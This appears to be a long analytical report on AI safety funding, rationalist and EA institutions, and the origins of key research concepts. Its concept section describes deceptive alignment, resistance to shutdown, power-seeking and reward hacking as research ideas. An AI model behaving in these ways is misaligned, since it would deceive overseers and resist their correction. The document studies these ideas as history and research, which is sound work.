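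Coefficient has been the larger source of research grants. It planned to spend about $40 million on a 2025 call for technical safety research in 21 areas, according to Longterm Wiki. That is four times the budget of Schmidt Sciences' first program, although some of the $40 million was open to researchers outside universities. Coefficient's staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they have since closed a call for proposals to spend more time looking for founders. This may reduce EA's role in universities, since a professor with students and teaching duties can answer a call more easily than start an organization. FLI has also paused its PhD fellowship.

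Governments also fund academics' safety work. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reports ten Canadian grants of $100,000 each, and ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists fifteen British projects with budgets of up to £500,000. Academics from outside EA also help steer public funding. Kolter, Bengio and Goldwasser are on the advisory board of the British government's Alignment Project, according to Schmidt Sciences.

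### How many machine learning researchers share the concern

If ordinary machine learning researchers worry about severe harm from AI, the AI safety field can recruit from thousands of people who have never had contact with EA. Surveys give very different impressions of how many are worried.

In the largest survey discussed here, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their main worry about AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses. Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. The University College London team concluded that most AI researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology.

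The 3 percent is a poor measure of how many researchers are concerned about human extinction, because each person could give only one main worry. If 100 researchers all rated their worry about misinformation at 9 out of 10 and about extinction at 8, none would name extinction, even though all of them took it very seriously.

The categories also split up the safety field's concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately from existential risk, at 4 percent, and the fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would probably fall under malicious use. Adding both categories to existential risk gives 17.6 percent, which is a generous upper limit because malicious use also covers ordinary crime and some answers fell into several categories. The responses date from the summer of 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

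Field (2025) asked a more direct question in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got a very different answer. About 77 percent of 111 experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About two-thirds were academics, and only 9 percent were safety researchers. Even if all the safety researchers agreed, about 75 percent of the other experts did too.

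This question is biased in the other direction. Agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" is easy and does not require anyone to rank catastrophe above other problems. Only a tenth of the 1,090 people Field contacted responded, and those interested in the subject had more reason to. Of the respondents, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but people who hold both may not want to spend their careers on the problem.

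The academics' concern does not seem to come mainly from the safety field's writing. In Field's sample, 70 percent of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. But the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. This may be because reading about safety persuades people, or because people who are already worried read more about it.

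Even a small percentage of machine learning researchers can be a large number of people. O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 people who had recently published AI papers. If 3 percent of them considered existential risk their greatest worry, that would be about 5,000 people, more than four times the AI safety workforce that Stephen McAleese estimated for 2025. The true number could be much lower, because barely 5 percent of those invited completed the survey. But even half that number would give the field more potential recruits outside EA than it has staff.

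Most other researchers who accept that the risks deserve attention have different priorities. A grant or an enthusiastic student could determine whether they work on safety. Donors may therefore have more influence over these academics than over someone like Bengio, who changed direction out of conviction and could attract money afterward.

### How much university research has no EA-linked funding

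The best available evidence is the count of conference papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. In 2026, 804 of the 954 safety papers (84 percent) had no backing from the safety organizations and funders on that paper's list. Correcting for affiliations the search probably missed lowers this to between 82 and 83 percent.

The papers behind this figure include work by companies, and not every backer on the list is EA-linked, so an estimate for universities requires further assumptions. A cautious calculation assumes that universities produced all of the papers with listed backing but only half of those without it, and that every listed backer was EA-linked. After correcting for missed affiliations, 394 of 561 university papers (70 percent) would have no EA-linked funding. The figure would be 94 percent if universities wrote all 954 papers and only a third of the papers with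 listed backing had EA money.

Even the range of 70 to 94 percent depends on researchers disclosing their funders, and a paper may not mention the fellowship that trained one of its authors. Pooled grants, such as the 60 that the AI Security Institute announced through the Alignment Project, are hard to classify. A good deal of safety research also doesn't appear in conference papers. MAISI, for example, plans to publish some of its results as lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would take too long. A count of papers could therefore miss much of what Coefficient's $10 million pays for.

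## The rationalist institutions and their separate history

Rationalists were working on AI risk more than a decade before effective altruism had a name, and effective altruism did not create their main institutions. But the two communities are now less separate than their origins suggest. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation stopped funding several rationalist groups, now funds almost half of the main grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). People from both communities have helped choose SFF's grants.

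### Two origins

| Year | Rationalist institutions | Effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The Singularity Institute opens | |
| 2006 | The blog Overcoming Bias begins | |
| 2007 | | GiveWell starts comparing charities |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens | Giving What We Can opens |
| 2011 | | The movement chooses its name |
| 2012 | The Center for Applied Rationality starts | |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | |

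Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They first hoped to bring about superhuman AI sooner, but Yudkowsky came to believe that it would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making it safe. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning. Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong, where readers could publish their own. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught similar ideas in workshops.

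The rationalist and EA communities seem to have started separately. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, published a long critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. He doubted both its arguments and its ability to carry out its plans. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, EA's main funder, which Karnofsky then led, gave the institute, by then called MIRI, $500,000. This was its first grant from Open Philanthropy, sixteen years after the institute was founded.

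Their aims also differ. Effective altruists start by asking how to help others most, and rationalists by asking how to form accurate beliefs and act on them. Someone could use LessWrong to become a better forecaster without ever giving to charity. But anyone who wants to compare charities needs accurate beliefs, and Yudkowsky hoped that people who reasoned well would take AI risk seriously. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on improving the reasoning of people working on AI safety.

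By then the two communities shared a good deal. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which had sponsored Overcoming Bias, shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Since 2018 the EA Forum has run on LessWrong's software. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, has helped choose grants for both the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, more respondents named Yudkowsky's writing than Will MacAskill's as an influence on their careers.

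### MIRI's income

Open Philanthropy was one of MIRI's most important donors for several years. After the $500,000 in 2016, it gave $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and about $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI then received two cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Together they exceeded everything Open Philanthropy had given it. MIRI had therefore found a substitute for its largest EA-linked donor, although it could not count on another windfall from rising cryptocurrency prices.

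The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has been another source. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1.607 million for MIRI, all from its main donor, Jaan Tallinn. Of this, $1.392 million was a matching pledge, which MIRI could claim only by raising money from other people. SFF uses such pledges partly to make its grantees less dependent on it, and they made up 28 percent of the money it recommended that year.

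Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were among the twelve people who evaluated applications for that round. Both sat on the main track, one of three panels, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. The rest came from the panel that included the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI ethics researcher Nell Watson. This split is what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares stayed out of decisions about their own employer, but their role as evaluators also illustrates how small the community is.

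### Lightcone and the loss of Good Ventures

Habryka's organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. It grew out of a team that began rebuilding LessWrong in 2017. Lightcone lost a large funder, Open Philanthropy, in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several areas. That decision was made by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who own and control this EA-linked funding, rather than by the staff who had recommended the grants.

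Tallinn's money became correspondingly more important. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.311 million for Lightcone, including a $500,000 matching pledge. It recommended about $1.2 million more for four other projects that used Lightcone as their receiving charity, but none of that was for LessWrong or Lighthaven. Grants to MIRI and for Lightcone's own work made up 8.5 percent of SFF's recommendations that year, so SFF funds much more than rationalist institutions. It also supported METR, MATS and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which received $117,000.

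Lightcone survived the loss of Good Ventures funding, though it may have come close to closing. A commenter on *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) wrote that Lightcone had seemed in danger of bankruptcy during its last two or three annual donation drives. The commenter called this "scuttlebutt," and charities have reasons to sound needy when they ask for donations. Still, the rumor would probably not have arisen if Lightcone's replacement funding had been secure.

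### SFF's second funder

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has moved in the opposite direction from Lightcone. Tallinn was its only funder in 2024 and 2025, and the only one it named when it opened applications for 2026. By the time it published its recommendations that September, Moskovitz had joined him. According to Manifund, Tallinn is funding $34.10 million (54 percent) of the $63.13 million recommended in the main round, and Moskovitz is funding the other $29.03 million.

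This is the first Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round in recent years for more than one funder. Manifund calls it the first, but SFF's announcement of an earlier $21.29 million round referred to "Funders" in the plural. Moskovitz's arrival is still a large change. Tallinn's contribution alone was almost the same as SFF's entire 2025 total of $34.33 million, so Moskovitz's money accounts for almost all the growth. If he left, SFF would shrink to about its previous size but would not have to close.

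| Institution | Main sources before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Individual donors, Open Philanthropy, cryptocurrency gifts | Up to $1.607m from Tallinn through SFF, plus other donors | Not established |
| Lightcone | Open Philanthropy until 2024, Tallinn, individual donors | Up to $1.311m from Tallinn through SFF, plus other donors | Includes fees from Lightcone Commons |
| SFF main round | Mostly Tallinn | Tallinn, $34.33m | Tallinn, $34.10m; Moskovitz, $29.03m |

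SFF counts as EA-linked only under the broad rule, because Tallinn is its main funder. If Moskovitz had given another $5.1 million, he would have been a larger funder than Tallinn. Counting Moskovitz's existing $29 million in the strict group would raise that group's share of the field's philanthropy in 2026 from 70 to 72 percent.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

SFF chooses its grants through the five-step "S-process," short for simulation process. It lets a donor rely on several advisers, whom SFF calls recommenders, without requiring them to agree.

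1. An organization applies and usually first receives a small, fast grant from one of SFF's speculation grantors. A recommender can also bring in an application that did not get one.
2. Each recommender estimates how much good an additional dollar would do for an applicant, depending on how much money the applicant already has. The first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher, and the fifth for a nicer office.
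3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
4. The funder makes similar estimates for the recommenders, deciding how valuable it would be to let each one direct another dollar.
5. Software uses all these numbers to simulate who would give what. The funder looks at the result and can adjust the final amounts.

Mowshowitz explains that the participants in the simulation take turns giving to whichever opportunity they value most at that moment. In an invented example, the funder trusts Ada with $300,000 and Bo with $200,000, and the two recommenders value a dollar given to each of three applicants as follows.

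| Applicant | Ada's value per dollar | Bo's value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Summer school | 10 up to $100,000, then 4 | 8 up to $200,000, then 2 |
| Policy group | 6 up to $200,000, then 1 | 0 |
| Theory lab | 0 | 5 up to $200,000, then 1 |

Suppose they give $100,000 at a time and Ada goes first. She gives to the summer school, where she values the next dollar at 10. Bo does the same, because the school has only $100,000 and he still values the next dollar there at 8. Once the school has $200,000, Ada values another dollar there at 4, so she gives to the policy group. Bo then gives to the theory lab, and Ada gives her last $100,000 to the policy group. The school and the policy group end up with $200,000 each and the lab with $100,000.

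Bo thinks the policy group is worthless and Ada thinks the lab is, yet both organizations get money. A committee that required a majority would have funded only the summer school. But the funder's trust in each recommender matters as much as the recommenders' opinions. If the funder had given Bo the whole $500,000, the policy group would have received nothing.

SFF also creates an artificial recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender," by averaging everyone's estimates with equal weight. It favors applicants with broad support, which offsets the process's tendency to favor those with a single enthusiastic backer. It accounted for $10.40 million of the 2026 main round.

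### What happened in the 2026 round

The recommended $63.13 million, spread across 115 grants, was more than twice the top of SFF's own estimate for the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that since 2024 SFF has run two smaller panels alongside its main one, with recommenders chosen for their focus on what it calls freedom and fairness. Most of the excess came from the freedom panel, which SFF expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million but which recommended $31.22 million. The main panel recommended $13.49 million and the fairness panel $8.02 million.

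A panel's name is a poor guide to what it funds. In 2025 the freedom panel recommended $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the panels combined. The panels matter more because they bring in different judges. The 2025 fairness panel, which directed about 5 percent of the money, included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*. The 2024 recommenders included the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander and the 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

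Recommenders struggled to keep up as the process grew. Mowshowitz, a recommender in four rounds, reports that more than 200 applications remained in 2026 after an initial filter. SFF asks recommenders to spend about 30 hours on the work, which allows at most about nine minutes per application, with no time for discussion. Mowshowitz has often worked much longer and still felt short of time. Applicants whom the recommenders already know are therefore likely to have an advantage, even if nobody intends it.

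Although the S-process involves many people in judging grants, the funders and administrators can still stop one. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers SFF's process, acknowledged that some grants recommended by evaluators had not been carried out. SFF withdrew another recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone began adapting this method for other donors before 2026. It ran Lightspeed Grants, a faster program with about five evaluators and Tallinn as its primary funder, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, an announcement on the EA Forum. The program recommended $9.62 million in grants, 45 percent of SFF's $21.29 million round. So a rationalist organization was recruiting applicants through EA's main website and using money from a donor both communities knew.

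Its successor, Lightcone Commons, opened in July 2026. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, listed these tentative funders for the first round:

| Funder | Tentative amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5m |
| Two anonymous donors | Over $3m and over $2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2m |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2m |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $300,000 together |

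These amounts add up to about $24 million. By November the platform expected to grant about $45 million, but it no longer published amounts for most funders, so the source of the other $21 million or so is unclear. It could have come from donors new to both communities, which would suggest independence, or from larger gifts by Tallinn and Moskovitz, which would suggest the opposite. Some of the money will also go outside AI safety. Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events, said it would receive $275,000.

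Each funder ranks projects, evaluators or both in the order they should receive money. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. With $10 million from Tallinn and $5 million from Moskovitz, a $150,000 project that both wanted to fund in full would cost Tallinn $100,000 and Moskovitz $50,000. If Moskovitz thought the project deserved only $90,000, they would split that amount, with Tallinn paying $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000, and Tallinn would pay the remaining $60,000 alone.

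No funder or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Evaluators, unlike those at SFF, don't have to look at every application, which should reduce the strain that Mowshowitz described. Funders can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit money. After committing, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from later rounds.

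Habryka has considerable influence over whose advice the funders see. Donors can bring their own evaluators, but he selects the rest, as he explains in the launch post. By November he had fifteen. Three of them, Yudkowsky, Soares and Habryka himself, lead or helped found MIRI or Lightcone. Two others, Caleb Parikh and Lowe Lundin, have led funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The list also includes Mowshowitz, Scott Alexander and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI. A donor who wants advice from outside both communities would probably have to bring their own evaluator.

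Lightcone charges 3 percent on top of each grant for running the platform, and evaluators receive another 2 percent. It charges large funders less and waived both fees for the Long-Term Future Fund, so a $45 million round would bring Lightcone at most about $1.3 million, nearly as much as SFF recommended for it in 2025. If rounds of this size were frequent, fees could replace a good part of the funding Lightcone lost from Good Ventures. Moskovitz is one of the people whose money funds Good Ventures, and at the full rate his $5 million would include $150,000 for Lightcone.

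### One network or two communities with a shared donor

The strongest evidence that rationalists and effective altruists form two communities is that Good Ventures treated them differently. It stopped supporting rationalist institutions but kept funding a great deal of other AI safety work, and Coefficient Giving continued to fund explicitly EA programs. MIRI and Lightcone also kept going without Good Ventures' continuing support, though Tallinn's backing weakens this as evidence of independence. Most organizations that lose a main funder do not have another billionaire who already likes their work.

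The case that rationalists and effective altruists form one network is stronger in grantmaking. Rationalists evaluate EA organizations, EA fund managers evaluate rationalist ones, and the same applications circulate among SFF, Lightcone Commons and the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightcone Commons describes its infrastructure as "opinionatedly neutral," meaning that people who strongly disagree should be able to use it. But for an applicant outside both communities, the communities' disagreements may matter less than the fact that both consult the same people.

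The rationalist institutions are more independent of EA than the system that funds them. MIRI and LessWrong are poor examples of EA projects, since they began earlier, have their own aims and survived after EA's largest donor withdrew. But the field can't rely on SFF and Lightcone Commons for money and judgment separate from EA networks, since Moskovitz now helps fund both SFF and Lightcone Commons.

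These institutions can pursue different strategies even when they share a donor. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, yet his philanthropic priorities include speed limits for AI development, certification of data centers, liability laws, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches. He also wants leading AI companies to inspect one another for security risks before they release models. He has promised at least $5 million for a prize to encourage such inspections, and will add up to $5 million more if other donors contribute twice as much. These priorities are closer to MIRI's call for governments to halt the development of superintelligence than to Anthropic's business plan.

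Moskovitz has a similar mixture of interests. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that he invested early in Anthropic and was a nonvoting observer on its board. He now worries that the company, and AI in general, is advancing too quickly for society to control. Neither man's safety strategy can be inferred from his investment, and the S-process does not require them to settle on one. Tallinn could direct most of his money through a recommender who wants to stop AI development, and Moskovitz through one who wants to work with the companies.

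Their finances may be harder to separate than their strategies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both donors are heavily exposed to AI and asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter thought such a crash was not especially unlikely. It could reduce the wealth of both SFF funders at once, and the rationalist institutions would then have fewer alternative funders than they did when Good Ventures withdrew.

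## Where the main research concepts came from

Rationalists, university researchers and AI companies produced eight of the AI safety field's main research concepts, often by building on one another's work. EA-linked donors supported some of this research, but none of the eight concepts clearly began as an EA-funded project. Companies and governments now use several of them for reasons that have little to do with EA. EA now influences research mostly through what its donors choose to fund.

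### Concepts about very advanced AI

Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources or staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Fear of uncontrollable machines is much older than EA. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems, gave the first clear account of why machines might seek power. Nick Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea its present name in 2012.

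EA-linked money later helped fund a mathematical version of Omohundro's 2008 argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simple decision problems, keeping one's options open is the best strategy for most goals. Turner worked at Oregon State University with support from the Long-Term Future Fund.

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down, even when its goals give it a reason to resist. This is hard to arrange because a system rewarded only for finishing its task has a reason to stop anyone from pressing its off-switch, while one rewarded too much for being off has a reason to press the switch itself. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed compensating the system so that it would expect the same reward whether it was shut down or left running. In 2015 he and three MIRI researchers,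 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, defined corrigibility and showed that such simple fixes still had flaws.

MIRI got most of its money from individual donors at the time. Open Philanthropy, EA's main funder, made its first grant to MIRI the following year "despite strong reservations about their research agenda," according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Corrigibility came out of that agenda. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) was also interested in the problem, and its researcher Laurent Orseau worked with Armstrong in 2016 on agents that would not learn to avoid interruptions.

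Mesa-optimization happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers intended. Yudkowsky had described a similar idea as "optimization daemons," but Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, including Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, gave the standard account in 2019. Open Philanthropy was by then a major donor to MIRI. Hubinger and colleagues also described deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that nobody changes its goal. Within about five years, Anthropic and Redwood Research had tested a commercial model for this kind of behavior, using a concept that came from the rationalist community.

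### Concrete problems and cooperative robots

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did more than any other paper to connect safety with ordinary machine learning. One of its five research problems was reward hacking, which it popularized and illustrated with an imagined cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and therefore closes its eyes. Amodei, Olah and colleagues did not claim to have discovered reward hacking. In another of their examples, simulated evolution was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. They also drew on Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target.

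The other four problems were avoiding harmful side effects, supervising systems when human feedback is expensive, letting them explore without doing serious damage, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Some of these had also appeared in earlier academic work. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, credits the exploration problem to 2014 work and the problem of unfamiliar conditions to a 2009 book, but credits the side-effects problem to Amodei and colleagues.

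Three of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. A grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported one author, Paul Christiano. Elon Musk had financed most of that grant program, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1.2 million. The paper thanks 29 people for feedback or discussions. At least four of them, including Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, held posts in EA organizations. The paper also thanks Jeff Dean of Google and the textbook author Peter Norvig. Effective altruists clearly took part in discussions about the work, but so did many leading machine learning researchers.

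In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues deliberately relied little on arguments about existential risk. They thought that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions." They placed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a separate "futurist community" whose work was more philosophical. Later writers tied the paper's agenda back to existential risk. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark in a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from human-level AI.

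Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed it at Berkeley in 2016, extending a method for inferring goals from behavior that Russell and Andrew Ng had published in 2000. A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to ask questions. It also has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's decision suggests that the robot is making a mistake.

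The Berkeley group had support from DARPA, the National Science Foundation, FLI and Russell's new center. Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder, later paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to provide the center with support services that universities often struggle to fund, and gave the initiative another $59,400 to help Dragan's laboratory.

### Concepts that companies helped to develop

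Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a neural network performs, much as an engineer reconstructs a program's source code from the finished software. Academics had already made images of what parts of a network respond to. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed tracing how those parts work together. For example, they found neurons that detect cars by combining the outputs of neurons that detect wheels and windows. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, where researchers extended the approach to language models in 2021.

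Companies did the research, but some had EA-linked funders. Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. Support for interpretability has since become much broader. Goodfire sells tools based on it, and DARPA funds university research on it.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers. A scaling policy commits a company in advance to stronger safeguards, or a pause, if these tests show that its models have reached specified abilities. Beth Barnes's team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. That May, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from companies, universities and nonprofits made the general case for such tests. Anthropic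 published the first scaling policy in September, using ideas that Barnes's team had helped develop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months.

### How learning from human preferences reached commercial models

Learning from human preferences means asking people to compare examples of a system's behavior and training the system to do what they prefer. It is useful when people can recognize good behavior but cannot write a formula for it. Companies now use the method to help train commercial chatbots. Its history involves academics, companies, people worried about existential risk and an EA-linked donor.

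Academics had the basic idea by 2011, when Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in France trained systems using people's rankings of their behavior. A year later, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State used comparisons between short stretches of behavior, although a computer simulated the human answers. Tadepalli later contributed to AI safety by co-writing Turner's paper on power-seeking.

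Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work with large neural networks. Their system ran three processes at once:

1. An agent acts in a video game or robot simulation and tries to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
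3. A second network learns to predict reward from the person's choices, which changes what the agent tries to do.

The calculation uses a statistical model from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. If the second network predicts total rewards of R(A) and R(B) for two clips, the probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

For example, if the predicted rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, the person is expected to choose A about 73 percent of the time. If people keep choosing B, training raises the predicted reward for B relative to A.

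With 700 human comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary training on simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. Atari games were harder, and results varied even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Akrour's group had asked people to judge whole performances, but Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

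*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* says that its algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour's and that its way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson's. But it motivates the work by citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on conflicts between human values and the objectives of AI systems. Three of the paper's six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind.

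In March 2017, three months before the paper came out, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, according to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and Christiano and Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the paper, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The grant probably came too late to pay for much of the 2017 research, but it supported OpenAI while its staff extended the method. They first let people demonstrate a task as well as judge attempts at it, as in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and then applied the method to language models.

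For a language model, people compare written answers instead of clips. OpenAI used this training for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic used it too. The work was both product development and alignment research. Customers want helpful answers, so the companies have a commercial reason to keep using it whatever happens to EA. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes the InstructGPT paper among the eight influential alignment papers it assesses, four of which are on learning from preferences.

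Without the safety researchers, companies would probably still have adopted the method eventually, since academics had already published its basic form, but they might have taken longer. Defending this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano later argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have had more and more reason to develop preference learning anyway. One commenter objected that preference learning accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that no other lab focused on capabilities, apart from Anthropic, had built a comparable system by then. The commenter also pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which may have lacked this training. Others gave more credit to ChatGPT's free, convenient interface.

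The method therefore has several origins. The technique itself came from universities, and *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of such methods, describes the 2017 paper as extending that earlier work. Much of the motive for developing it came from concern about advanced AI. Companies supplied the staff and computers, and one of them had a large EA-linked grant. None of this implies that a company using the method now needs EA's help.

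The table sorts all eight concepts by origin.

| Concept | First clear statement | Main institutions | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, 2008 | Self-Aware Systems, then Oxford | Company and academic |
| Corrigibility | Soares and colleagues, 2015 | MIRI and Oxford | Mainly rationalist |
| Mesa-optimization | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | MIRI and others | Rationalist, partly EA-funded |
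| Reward hacking | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities | Company and academic |
| Learning from human preferences | Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | French research groups, then OpenAI and DeepMind | Academic, then company with some EA money |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Berkeley | Academic |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Company with some EA money |
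| Capability evaluations and scaling policies | Shevlane and colleagues and Anthropic, 2023 | Alignment Research Center, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Company and EA-linked nonprofit |

### How a community passes on its priorities

A concept can start outside EA and still reach most researchers through EA networks. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines what members of such networks do and how they share knowledge. It covers web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

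Ahmed and colleagues concluded that overlapping groups interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community," with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and follows safety research on the community's forums. The same network has influenced which problems the student cares about, which job they take and which research they read. Forecasts can also make some problems look more urgent than others, and a prize can attract an outsider to a question the community has chosen.

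Ahmed began the study because Sam Bankman-Fried's money was giving a close-knit community much more reach. In an interview in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described computer science professors using FTX Future Fund money to take time off from teaching. They thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the donor's aims. These professors may have had no other tie to EA, yet the fund influenced what they worked on.

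The study explains how EA's influence could spread, but it can't show how much of the field EA influences, because Ahmed and colleagues chose settings where EA ideas were prominent and left out parallel communities. Their paper appeared in a special issue on power in AI, whose editors gathered critical papers that had struggled to find a publisher and had the authors review one another's work. Reviewers with similar views may have been less likely to question the claim that these groups form one community.

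Ahmed has since argued that the community's ideas reach the public through the press. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI came from the safety field. Her estimate suggests that the field is prominent, but it would show the same of EA only if the field and the movement were largely the same.

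### The gap between safety and ethics research

Co-authorship data offer a more systematic way to look for closed networks. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one category. Safety specialists did 74 percent of their collaborating with other safety specialists, and ethics specialists did 68 percent of theirs with other ethics specialists.

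The two groups are separate but still connected. A chain of at most five co-author links joins 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent if labels are randomly assigned in the same network. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the groups, but this figure is still 53 percent with random labels, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from a split between safety and ethics.

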